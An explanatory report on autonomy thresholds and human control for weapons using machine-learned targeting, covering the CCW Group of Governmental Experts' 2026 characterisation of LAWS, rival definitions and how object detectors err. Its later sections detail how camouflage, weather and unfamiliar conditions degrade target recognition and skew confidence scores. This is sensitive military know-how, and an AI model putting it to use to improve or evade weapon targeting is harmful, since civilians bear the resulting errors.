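# Autonomy Thresholds and Meaningful Human Control for Weapons with Machine-Learned Targeting

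## How weapons find and attack targets, and where people decide

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has switched it on, can select and attack a target without anyone approving that particular attack. Diplomats at the United Nations talks on the subject call it a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), and campaigners call it a killer robot. Few of these weapons look like robots, and some are decades old. Governments worry about them more now, partly because armed forces want to use them against more kinds of target, and partly because of machine-learned targeting, in which engineers build target-recognition software by fitting a model to example data instead of writing the rules by hand. This way of building the software is increasingly common.

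Some governments have rules that apply only to weapons above a certain degree of autonomy, and many want an international treaty that would do the same. An autonomy threshold is the point at which such a rule treats a weapon as autonomous enough to need extra limits, special approval or a ban. Where to set it depends on the steps in an attack and whether a person or the weapon performs each one.

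### One attack, step by step

Armed forces break an attack into steps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the American military's manual on targeting, lists six steps for targets that turn up at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An air force might follow these steps to attack a missile launcher that the enemy keeps moving between patches of woodland.

Targeting begins with a search. Drones, aircraft and radio receivers sweep an area for possible targets, such as a shape under netting or a burst of radar. The detection may come from a person watching video or from software that flags every shape resembling a vehicle. It means only that the object deserves a closer look. Analysts may discard it, put it on a no-strike list, or keep the sensors on it because they cannot yet identify it.

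Operators next identify the object by turning more sensors on it to establish what it is and exactly where it is. They use its appearance, its electronic emissions or a coded radio challenge that friendly forces know how to answer. They also estimate how long it will stay there. From then on, a person or device has to keep track of it. If the launcher drives under a bridge and the sensors lose it, the operators will probably have to identify it again.

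Most of the human judgement happens during selection, the step that the manual confusingly calls "target". Staff officers check that striking the launcher fits the commander's orders and is allowed by the law and the rules of engagement (a force's own instructions on when it may fire). They choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians, and an authorised person approves the attack. Software can rank the candidates, match weapons to them and run the damage estimate. But American commanders may not decide on a strike that could kill civilians using only a formula or a casualty figure, and the most sensitive cases go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

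The next step is engagement. The crew receives the order to fire and keeps checking the target's identity until the moment it fires. Analysts then examine what the weapon hit. If the weapon clearly missed, the commander may authorise another attack.

Lawyers and diplomats call identifying, selecting and engaging a target the critical functions, and an autonomous weapon performs all of them after launch. In the woodland case, a commander might send up a weapon programmed to attack any launcher of a given type within a certain area over the next two hours. The weapon carries a target profile, which is the sensor pattern or category of object it is set to attack. It searches, compares its sensor data with the profile, and strikes when the two match.

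People still made checks in this attack, but they made them earlier and about a category of target. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari describes selection as a gradual narrowing of candidates in which the operator picks the class of target and the system finds a member of it. On that account, even a truly autonomous weapon does not select targets entirely by itself. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a strike, or precisely when and where.

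### In, on and out of the loop

Most writing on the subject sorts weapons by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, gives the usual meanings. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, nobody needs to intervene after activation.

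The scheme is easy to remember but misleading. "In the loop" suggests that a person controls the weapon until it strikes, yet this class includes fire-and-forget missiles, which steer themselves after launch with no further input from the operator who chose the target. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, would drop the loop language for this reason. He notes that the directive never uses the phrase "human in the loop". It requires human judgement over the use of force, which people can exercise before launch.

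Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile for use where radio links fail. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and its seeker then uses image-recognition software to find an aircraft. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz compares this to firing today's radar-guided missiles, but with a smarter seeker. The comparison seems right about when people decide, but it leaves out a difference in what they decide. A pilot who fires at one aircraft on the radar screen has chosen that aircraft, while a pilot who fires into an area where enemy aircraft are probably flying has chosen only a kind of aircraft, and the software picks the individual target.

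An operator "on the loop" may be unable to follow events quickly enough to supervise the weapon. The Phalanx, for example, is a radar-guided Gatling gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to shoot down missiles and aircraft that get close to a ship. Sailors normally control it directly, but when more threats are coming in than a person can follow, the operator switches it to an automatic mode that fires faster than any human could. The operator may still be able to stop it, but has to decide whether to do so without being able to follow all the threats.

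The power to stop a weapon can also become a formality. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, objects that a user can have every means of control without any duty to use it, and that a kill switch nobody will ever touch is not enough. Holland Michel adds that some people in the debate count the work of an engineer who coded part of the targeting software years before the battle as human control.

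The same weapon can also fall into different autonomy categories, as the Phalanx does when a sailor changes its mode. Readers therefore learn more by asking when a person made the last decision, whether it concerned a particular object or only a type of object, and what anyone could still have changed afterwards.

### Weapons that attack and software that advises

Much of the military AI in the news does not fire anything. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or attacks to people but does not itself release a weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, by Blanchard and Bruun (2025), two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares these systems with autonomous weapons. It divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, developing lists of targets, carrying out the mission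 and assessing the result. An autonomous weapon operates only while the mission is being carried out. Decision support can be used in almost any phase, for instance to draw up target lists from patterns in people's behaviour or to estimate damage after a strike. Israel reportedly has a system called "Where's Daddy?" that uses mobile-phone locations to alert operators when a person already marked as a target arrives at a given place.

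The most important difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support software is how a mistake leads to a death. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it. If decision-support software makes the same mistake, it leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. How much protection this gives depends on the person, and people tend to trust a machine's answer over their own reasoning, which psychologists call automation bias.

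The distinction between a weapon and an adviser can also be unclear in the field. The same American Patriot air-defence missile hardware has a manual mode, in which the system detects and selects a target and a person decides whether to fire, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a fixed distinction between weapon and adviser may not be much use at the moment of attack, and that policymakers should look at how a force has configured the system and who has authority to fire. That is sensible, but it makes rules harder to draft, because it is easier to describe a machine in a treaty than to describe how it is set up.

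### Older than machine learning

A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. A contact mine detects a ship's hull or a person's foot and explodes with no human involved, so the ICRC treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. In 1907, states agreed on rules for automatic contact mines at sea, including a requirement that mines become harmless once the user has lost control of them. States restricted land mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. In 1997, most states banned anti-personnel mines by treaty because fencing and time limits had not protected civilians well enough.

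Ship-defence guns such as the Phalanx, which more than twenty other states have adopted, automate far more of the sequence than a mine. The Phalanx searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, searching for the emissions of an enemy air-defence radar, and dives on the source. The makers of many later loitering munitions say an operator must authorise each strike, so the type as a whole is not autonomous. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) lists the countries that had robotic sentry guns, loitering weapons with autonomous engagement, and active protection systems, which defend vehicles against incoming fire.

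Apart from mines, these older weapons have caused surprisingly little alarm, largely because of how armed forces use them. They mostly attack missiles, radars and warships. Most operate where there are no civilians, many are fixed in place, and an operator supervises nearly all of them in real time. Their target profiles are also narrow. A radar of a certain type transmits in a recognisable way, and an incoming missile heads for the ship far faster than a fishing boat could. An engineer can write such a profile down as a rule, and a lawyer or commander can read it, or have it explained, and work out what else might trigger the weapon.

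Engineers train a targeting model by showing it many examples of, say, armoured vehicles, while a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until it sorts the examples correctly. Nobody writes the sorting rule or can simply read it from the numbers afterwards. The model can recognise objects that are hard to describe briefly, such as a truck half hidden by trees, and Sari expects this to lead to autonomous targeting against more kinds of target in more kinds of place. Those places will include areas where civilians live. Weapons will therefore operate in harder surroundings while their behaviour also becomes harder to predict, and models can fail when conditions differ from those they were built for. The ICRC worries most about systems that continue to change after an attack has begun. That objection does not apply to a model whose numbers engineers freeze before launch, but it may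 still be unclear why the model classifies something as a tank.

### What the law asks of the attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, already applies to all of these weapons. Three of its duties recur throughout the debate. *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains their standard wording.

Distinction means that attackers may direct their fire only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who surrender, or whose wounds leave them defenceless, are also protected. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must assume that they are. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances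 at the time, so its status can change by the hour. A tank nearly always qualifies, but a bus carrying troops to the front probably stops qualifying once they get off.

Even when a target is lawful, the proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The treaty gives no ratio for comparing these two unlike things, so someone has to weigh them.

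Under the rules on precautions in attack, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and give warning where circumstances permit. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

All of this assumes that a person is judging a particular situation, but a person who uses an autonomous weapon acts before that situation exists. The ICRC says users must therefore judge in advance every strike that might follow, across the whole area and time in which the weapon is active, which they can do only if they keep both small. Sari objects that the duty to verify concerns the actual object under attack, so nobody can finish verifying until the weapon has found that object. If Sari is right, some of the checking has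 to happen after launch.

### The talks in Geneva

States discuss these problems mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block what all the others want, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters. Human Rights Watch (2026) and other campaigners blame years of stalemate largely on states that have exploited this rule. Informal talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is made up of state delegations despite its name, has done the drafting. Its sessions totaled ten days in 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Its working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included a warning that no part of the text had consensus until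 all of it did.

On 4 September 2026, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a set of elements for a possible international instrument. In November, Anews reported, the CCW's review conference gave the group two more years of work but no mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the earlier draft of these elements first characterises the weapons it covers, then addresses prohibitions, human judgement and control, and testing.

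Anyone who sets an autonomy threshold, in a treaty or in a defence ministry's own policy, must decide which systems it covers. This is difficult because an operator can move a Patriot battery across the threshold by turning a switch. The treaty or policy must also specify what people have to do about the systems it covers, and at what point between the first search and the strike they have to do it.

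## Which weapons count as autonomous

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons now share a description of the systems they are discussing. Paragraph 25 of the September report by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), in substance, as a combination of one or more weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operating the system. Diplomats call this a working characterisation, not a definition, and one of its subparagraphs allows states to revise it.

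Several of these phrases have more than one plausible meaning, so hours before the adoption the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out the understandings on which the group had worked. A United Nations transcript of the session includes them. The paragraph only defines which weapons the rest of the text covers. Falling under it does not make a weapon illegal, but the prohibitions and the human-control measures of paragraph 36 then apply.

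### What paragraph 25 covers

The words "is capable of" mean that a system counts if it can do these things, whatever its makers built it for. India had wanted the words "designed to", and China proposed to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". In a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), China's delegate argued that a device for marking targets or lighting up a battlefield might kill someone in extreme circumstances and would then count as a LAWS. In den Bosch replied that the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun had turned out to be a superb anti-tank weapon, and that intentions are not always clear.

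In den Bosch made the stronger argument in this exchange. A manufacturer could exclude almost any munition from China's wording by describing it as an anti-vehicle weapon, even though vehicles have crews. A flare that burns a soldier has not selected or engaged anybody, so the paragraph probably would not cover it anyway.

Delegations disagreed as much about the word "lethal". South Korea and others wanted the opening sentence to mention lethal force. Panama objected that a civilian hit by such a weapon might lose a limb and survive, and asked whether the weapon would then fall outside the text. In den Bosch said he needed the phrase "with lethal force" to get consensus, and he referred worried delegations to subparagraph B, which keeps a weapon within the characterisation even though armed forces can also use it without killing anyone. A munition that could kill a tank crew therefore still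 counts when it destroys an empty radar truck.

The phrase "without intervention by a human being operating the system" refers to what happens while the weapon is working. People build, program and launch every weapon, so their involvement at those stages cannot distinguish autonomous weapons from others. An operator who watches the system and could stop it, but does not, has not intervened in any ordinary sense, so supervised weapons seem to count as autonomous.

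The drafters had the most difficulty with the human role in choosing targets. People supply every autonomous weapon's target profile, so if supplying a profile counted as choosing the target, no weapon would be autonomous. Subparagraph A therefore provides that a system still falls within the characterisation even if a human being has designed, programmed or otherwise determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. It makes an exception when the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or "specific group of targets".

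In den Bosch gave a particular formation that personnel have identified as an example of a specific group. A category or class within which the system works out which objects to attack is not a specific group. The exception therefore applies if a commander finds a column of twelve tanks on a road and sends a munition against that column, but not if the commander sends the same munition to look for tanks along that road.

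Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia wanted the text to read "group of specific targets", as the ICRC had also suggested. Bangladesh argued that people should determine every target in the group, because a "specific group" might let the system pick out individuals within a broader category. The chair, in den Bosch, had deliberately avoided that wording because, he said, the word "group" would add nothing if each member had to be a specific target. The disagreement would matter if a civilian fuel truck joined the column of tanks. Bangladesh's wording requires the commander to have determined each vehicle, and nobody has determined the truck. Under the chair's wording, it is enough that the commander has determined the column, and the software may be left to sort out which vehicles belong to it.

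Brazil and Ireland were also worried about time. Ireland's delegate argued that the longer a weapon operates, the less reliable the operator's original assessment of the target becomes. In den Bosch tried to address this by adding "and the moment of engagement" to the exception, with systems in mind that lie dormant long after people have set their targets. Singapore replied that nobody can determine in advance exactly when a missile or torpedo will strike a moving target. The United Kingdom made a similar objection and suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead. The understandings that In den Bosch recorded on the last day set no limit on how old a commander's identification of a formation may be.

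The exception also makes a weapon's status depend partly on how it is used, which the words "is capable of" seemed to prevent. A Patriot battery can fire by itself whichever mode its crew has chosen, so the opening sentence always covers it. In manual mode, however, a person has to approve the machine's choice of target, and the exception excludes the battery if that approval counts as determining the target. The text can reasonably be read either way, and a government that wants its weapon outside the characterisation will prefer to say that approval counts.

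### The dispute over "identify"

In September 2025, the draft from the chair of the GGE on LAWS covered systems that can "select and engage a target". Whether to add "identify" was one of the most debated issues at that month's session, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. By December, the GGE was working with "identify, select, and engage".

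A longer list of functions can make a definition cover fewer weapons, because a system must perform every function on the list to count as autonomous. Suppose that software on a reconnaissance drone recognises several vehicles as rocket launchers and passes their positions to a munition, which chooses one and dives on it. The munition has selected and engaged a target, but if the definition also requires it to identify the target, its owner could say that it isn't autonomous because the drone's software did the identifying.

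Subparagraph A prevents a government from going further and arguing that people do the identifying whenever they write a target profile. Under that argument, any weapon that finds targets by profile would fail the test. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported that the chair's team had restored "identify" and added the subparagraph to address fears of narrowing the definition. Because of the phrase "operate together", the reconnaissance drone and the munition in the two-drone case can count as one combination that performs all three functions.

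The extra word, "identify", narrows the text only if "select" does not already cover it. In a briefing on killer robots, UNA-UK (2018), a British association that supports the UN, quoted an older ICRC definition that treated searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selecting, which would make "identify" redundant. On a narrower reading, selecting means only picking one candidate from several that a person or machine has already recognised, so "identify" is a separate condition.

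Sari traces the group's shifts between inclusive and narrow readings and concludes that drafters have put too much weight on the words that connect the functions. Sari would look instead at how the operator and the system divide the work. Subparagraph A comes fairly close to this approach because it distinguishes people who determine a class of targets from people who determine the target itself. Which weapons the paragraph covers probably depends more on subparagraph A than on the verbs in the opening sentence.

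### Three other definitions

The ICRC (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. This is the broadest of the main definitions because it lists two functions, does not require lethality and has no written exception for groups. The ICRC nevertheless called the draft of paragraph 25 circulating in August "workable and principled" and urged states not to reduce its scope. It seems to have preferred a slightly narrower text with consensus behind it to further negotiation over the wording.

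Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. In American practice, the same anti-tank missile can therefore fall into either category. It is semi-autonomous when an operator fires it at a particular tank, and autonomous when the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find tanks on its own. The exception in paragraph 25 works similarly.

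The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers weapons that already exist. The United States has told the UN that it wrote the definition after surveying its own arsenal, and that it intends the definition to describe weapons such as the Phalanx and the shipboard air-defence system Aegis. Senior officials review some of the weapons that meet the definition.

China's 2018 position paper for the GGE took a very different approach, listing five basic characteristics of a LAWS. The weapon is lethal. It operates without human intervention or control throughout its task. Nobody can terminate it once it has started. It kills and maims indiscriminately, regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. It also evolves, learning from its surroundings and extending its abilities beyond what people expect.

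A weapon qualifies only if it has all of these features, and almost nothing an army would want to buy does. Commanders have little use for a weapon that they cannot stop and that attacks regardless of the target. The law also already covers much of this category because, as the ICRC points out, it prohibits weapons that users cannot reliably direct at specific military objectives. A government could support a ban on such weapons and still build every loitering munition it plans to.

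By August 2026, China was arguing for a test of design purpose instead of the full list, and it joined the consensus in September without getting that test. The 2018 paper is still useful for comparison because it shows how few weapons a strict-sounding definition can cover.

### Five systems under four definitions

Applying the definitions to particular systems shows where they differ. Most of the entries below are based on the definitions' wording, and a government defending its own weapon could dispute some of them.

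| System | Paragraph 25 | ICRC | Directive 3000.09 | China's 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Unclear: it may not "identify" anything | Autonomous, in a rudimentary way | Outside: the directive does not apply to mines | Outside: it does not learn |
| Ship-defence gun in automatic mode | Covered | Autonomous | Autonomous, with operator supervision | Outside: the crew can stop it, and it does not learn |
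| Drone following a target that its operator locked | Outside: a person determined the target | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| Loitering munition hunting a class of vehicle | Covered | Autonomous | Autonomous | Outside, unless nobody can stop it, it attacks indiscriminately and it learns |
| Software that lists targets for approval | Outside on its own | Not autonomous: it engages nothing | Not a weapon system | Outside |

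The definitions disagree most about mines. The ICRC counts them as autonomous even though they have no computer. The American directive explicitly excludes mines and unguided munitions, according to the Congressional Research Service's primer. Under paragraph 25, the answer depends largely on the fuse. A mine that reacts to weight does not identify anything in the usual sense, while one that compares engine noise with a stored profile comes much closer to doing so. The United Kingdom objected to "moment of engagement" partly because it did not want the phrase to cover mines and other munitions already in use. A crude mine fits China's description better than any modern drone does, lacking only the ability to learn. It is lethal, it works unattended, nobody can call it off, and it cannot tell an army lorry from a bus.

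Ship-defence guns raise the question of whether a text about new dangers should cover old weapons that have caused few complaints. The wording of paragraph 25 covers a gun that can find and shoot down aircraft by itself, since it could kill a pilot. The Czech delegate warned against readings that would automatically include air and missile defences, or the active protection systems on vehicles, which have very little time to respond. In den Bosch's insistence on capability leaves no obvious room for such a general exemption. The American definition readily covers the same guns, perhaps because its drafters had them in mind. A government's concerns about the label depend on the obligations that come with it.

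The four definitions agree about the locked drone only while the lock holds. Suppose the vehicle passes behind a barn, the drone loses it, and the software then locks onto a similar vehicle coming out the other side, which the drone attacks. The software, rather than the operator, has chosen that target. If the drone does this routinely when it loses its target, its owner can hardly keep relying on the operator's original choice. Outsiders will seldom be able to tell whether a given drone can only follow a target or can also reacquire one, because that depends on its software.

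Only China's definition excludes the loitering munition, but the others would no longer all give the same result if its orders changed. If a commander sent it against one particular column, it would leave the American category of autonomous weapons and fall within the exception in paragraph 25. The ICRC's preference for "group of specific targets" suggests that its classification would depend on whether someone had selected the individual vehicles.

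### Whether targeting software is part of the weapon

All four definitions leave out software that only lists targets for people to approve. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, have argued instead that targeting software is itself part of the weapon.

There are good reasons to count targeting software as part of the weapon even when it runs elsewhere. The same recognition model can run inside a munition or on a server at headquarters, and it can misidentify a tractor as a tank in either place. If only the hardware that explodes counts as the weapon, an armed force could take its most error-prone component outside the rules by moving the code to another machine. Paragraph 25 also allows for a weapon in several pieces, and software at a headquarters can surely be one of the "technological components" it mentions. Mexico had defended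 an earlier phrase, "functionally integrated", because the parts of a LAWS need not be physically joined, and In den Bosch replaced it with "operate together" as a simpler way to say the same thing.

Sari gives the main reason for distinguishing decision-support software from autonomous weapons. The law's rules on weapons cover only systems that use force themselves, which the software does not. Australia took a similar position in Geneva, where its delegate understood that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that provide information to a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS).

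Counting software as part of a weapon because it contributes to an attack would also create a practical problem. Maps, weather forecasts, radar displays and intelligence databases all shape the choice of targets, and errors in any of them can kill people. Lawyers would therefore have to review most of a headquarters' systems as weapons, and they would probably do it badly.

The CSIS argument is strongest where the software's output goes straight to a weapon. If software draws up a target list and a drone attacks whatever is on it, the two together identify, select and engage targets, and calling only the drone autonomous would be artificial. Australia's reading is hard to reconcile with the text in that case. If an officer decides on each strike, the software is better treated as decision support, although bad recommendations can do great harm when the officer has twenty seconds to decide.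 An armed force could turn the second arrangement into the first by removing the approval step, without changing the recognition code.

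## How machine-learned targeting works and errs

The recognition software in a loitering munition or a headquarters system is usually an object detector, a program that searches images for certain kinds of objects. Engineers train it on a limited set of examples, and its users then decide how strong a match to require. Both steps can introduce errors, and an enemy can cause more.

### From labelled pictures to a target

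Engineers start with images in which people have drawn a box around each relevant object and given it a class, such as "tank" or "truck", and they train the model until its boxes and classes match theirs. The model depends heavily on these examples, and military examples are hard to get. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) says that military datasets are often small and sensitive, and that public sources offer little variety. Some researchers collect what they can online. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) took its 18,421 test frames from Telegram, X and YouTube, where people post the footage they want others to see.

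When the trained detector receives a new image, it outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Many of the boxes have low scores and contain nothing of interest. The user therefore sets a confidence cut-off, and the software treats only boxes with higher scores as targets. It normally discards the rest, so people working with the output never learn that something scored just below the cut-off.

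In video, tracking software links the boxes from one frame to the next to keep following the same truck. If it links the wrong boxes, it attaches a correct identification to a different vehicle. In the last step, a decision-support system presents the object to a person as a possible target, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks it.

### The cut-off and the arithmetic of rare targets

A lower cut-off detects more real targets but also accepts more objects that only resemble them. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) used detectors to label cars in computer-generated aerial images. At low cut-offs the software labelled more things that were not cars, and at high ones it labelled fewer cars. They tried five values between 0.3 and 0.7, and no value worked best across their datasets.

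The same score can mean different things in different models. Fang and colleagues counted a bounding box as a definite car at a score of 0.7 for two of their detectors and 0.95 for two others. An order to attack only above 0.8 would mean little unless it also specified the model.

The usual measure of wrongful nominations is precision, the share of nominated objects that are real targets:

precision = correct nominations ÷ (correct nominations + wrong nominations)

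Suppose a drone surveys 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are valid targets and 980 are civilian. Its detector finds 95% of the valid targets and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian vehicles. It therefore nominates 19 valid targets and about 20 civilian vehicles, for a precision of about 49%. The manufacturer could truthfully say that the detector correctly rejects 98% of civilian vehicles, even though about half of the vehicles it nominates would be civilian.

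Moving the cut-off changes both rates at once. The figures below are illustrative, with the same 1,000 vehicles throughout.

| Cut-off | Valid targets found | Valid targets missed | Wrong nominations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (finds 99%, flags 10% of others) | about 20 | 0 or 1 | 98 | 17% |
| Middle (finds 95%, flags 2%) | 19 | 1 | about 20 | 49% |
| High (finds 80%, flags 0.2%) | 16 | 4 | about 2 | 89% |

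The best row depends on the situation. A ship's crew under missile attack may prefer the first, because a missed missile can sink the ship and there may be nothing else in the sky to hit by mistake. The third is easier to justify over a town, though the commander has to accept that some enemy vehicles will get away. The European Institute of the Mediterranean (IEMed, 2025) says more generally that the level at which an armed force accepts an identification affects how discriminating its campaign is. An engineer may well set that level, but doing so is a military and legal decision.

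Precision also depends on how common targets are. If *p* is the share of objects that are valid targets, *d* the share of those that the detector finds, and *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then:

precision = *dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is small, almost every object the detector scans is a potential false alarm. With 2 valid targets among the 1,000 vehicles, the middle setting would produce about 2 correct nominations and 20 wrong ones, a precision of 9%. In an armoured formation where 900 of the 1,000 are valid, more than 99% of nominations at the same setting would be correct. This is one reason limits on where and when a weapon may search matter so much.

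Targets can be rarer in real imagery than in the example. Fang and colleagues cut aerial photographs of Utah into 270,557 test tiles, of which 1,510, or about one in 180, contained a small vehicle. A detector with the middle setting's rates would flag about 1,430 of those tiles correctly and 5,380 wrongly. These vehicles were ordinary cars, which are far more common than rocket launchers. On a test set in which half the tiles contained a vehicle, the same detector would have a precision of 98%.

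### When conditions change

A model's detection and false-alarm rates hold only for conditions like those in which it was tested. The rates change under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) lists differences in geography, sensors and seasons among the common causes of distribution shift in drone imagery.

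Researchers usually report the effect as average precision, a score out of 100. It combines precision with the share of objects found, across all cut-offs. Stricter versions also require the box to fit the object closely. A score of 50 does not mean the detector misses half its targets, and scores from different datasets are hard to compare, but a fall within one experiment is informative.

In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a vehicle detector on infrared drone images from three collections. It scored 63.3 on new images from the same collections, 50.8 on a fourth collection with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on a fifth that a drone filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up.

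The last drop was partly due to the fifth collection being harder. When the team added real infrared images from each new collection to the training data, the scores rose to 67.5 and 52.3, so even a well-prepared detector did worse on the low-altitude images. The gap between 25.6 and 52.3 is a fairer measure of the damage from unfamiliar conditions, and it is still about half of the higher score. Artificial infrared images, made from ordinary colour photographs of the new places, closed part of that gap. An armed force may have such photographs of a future battlefield, but it will rarely have labelled infrared video.

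Camouflage is a domain shift that the enemy causes on purpose. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. On the seven types for which they also found camouflaged examples, the detector's score fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it. Branches and leaves lowered the score most. Adding artificial camouflage to the training photographs raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9.

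The vehicles in that test were mostly close to the camera and plainly visible. The detector could generally find them but had trouble telling the types apart. The seven types included the German Leopard 2, the American M1A2 and the Russian T-90, so the detector could mistake one army's tank for another's.

The weakest results come from models that had never trained on military images. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at TNO and several European defence companies, tested eight families of widely used detectors on 3,316 frames of unpublished military footage from France and Norway. The models only had to find people and vehicles. The best reached 29.3 under the lenient scoring rule, and none reached 10 under the strict rule for small objects seen from the air.

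These numbers somewhat understate what the models could do, because some boxes scored lower for leaving out a tank's gun barrel, which hardly matters when the aim is to detect whether a tank is there. The study is good evidence against putting a free detector from the internet into a weapon, but much weaker evidence about the best detectors that armed forces train on their own secret images.

Weather can also cause errors. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, covered pictures of 18 vehicle types with simulated obstructions. One model's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when vertical bars hid about 80% of the picture, and by 60 points when simulated rain hid the same share. Rain reduced accuracy more because it broke up the whole image, while the bars left gaps large enough to show whole wheels and turrets.

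In the same study, retraining the last stage of another model on military vehicles raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%. The share of that accuracy it kept in simulated snow, averaged over every level of cover, dropped from 54% to 36%, which works out to an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before retraining and 32% after. A buyer who tested the model only on clear days would therefore overestimate its accuracy in snow by more after retraining than before.

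### Scores that no longer mean what they did

A user can allow for a weak detector's errors if its confidence scores are accurate. A detector is calibrated when its scores match how often it is correct, so that about 80% of detections scored 0.8 are right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of research on detectors in unfamiliar settings, reports that calibration often breaks down under distribution shift, when inputs differ from the training data. Wrong detections may then get high scores and correct ones low scores, and the calibration error can vary with the object's class, its size or its position in the image.

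*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) measured the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy at reading digits, a much simpler task than identifying targets. The gap averaged 1.5 percentage points on the kinds of digits the model had trained on and 16.2 points on a different collection. If a model's confidence can be that much too high or too low on digits, a commander has little reason to trust a score of 0.9 that a model gives to an infrared image from a new country.

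Engineers can correct the scores, though this is difficult without labelled examples from the new conditions, and it does not make the detector better at finding objects. In a street-scene experiment described in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), recalibration improved the scores in fog, but the detector still located objects less well. The paper also notes that engineers commonly choose cut-offs once, using images like the training images, so there is no guarantee of how many objects the detector will miss in other weather.

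Another remedy is a monitor that raises an alarm when images look unfamiliar. Almansour and Tonguz tried three freely available tools and found that they differed in what they detected and how long they took, which matters on a drone with a small computer. Alarms can also be wrong. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) trained one type of radar-image classifier fifty times and examined four of the resulting models closely. On one set of 1,345 images, one model flagged 48% as unusual and another flagged 92%, although the models on average classified those images very well. If every such alarm stopped a weapon from firing, it would seldom fire, and its users would be tempted to switch the monitor off.

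### Decoys, printed patterns and identical mistakes

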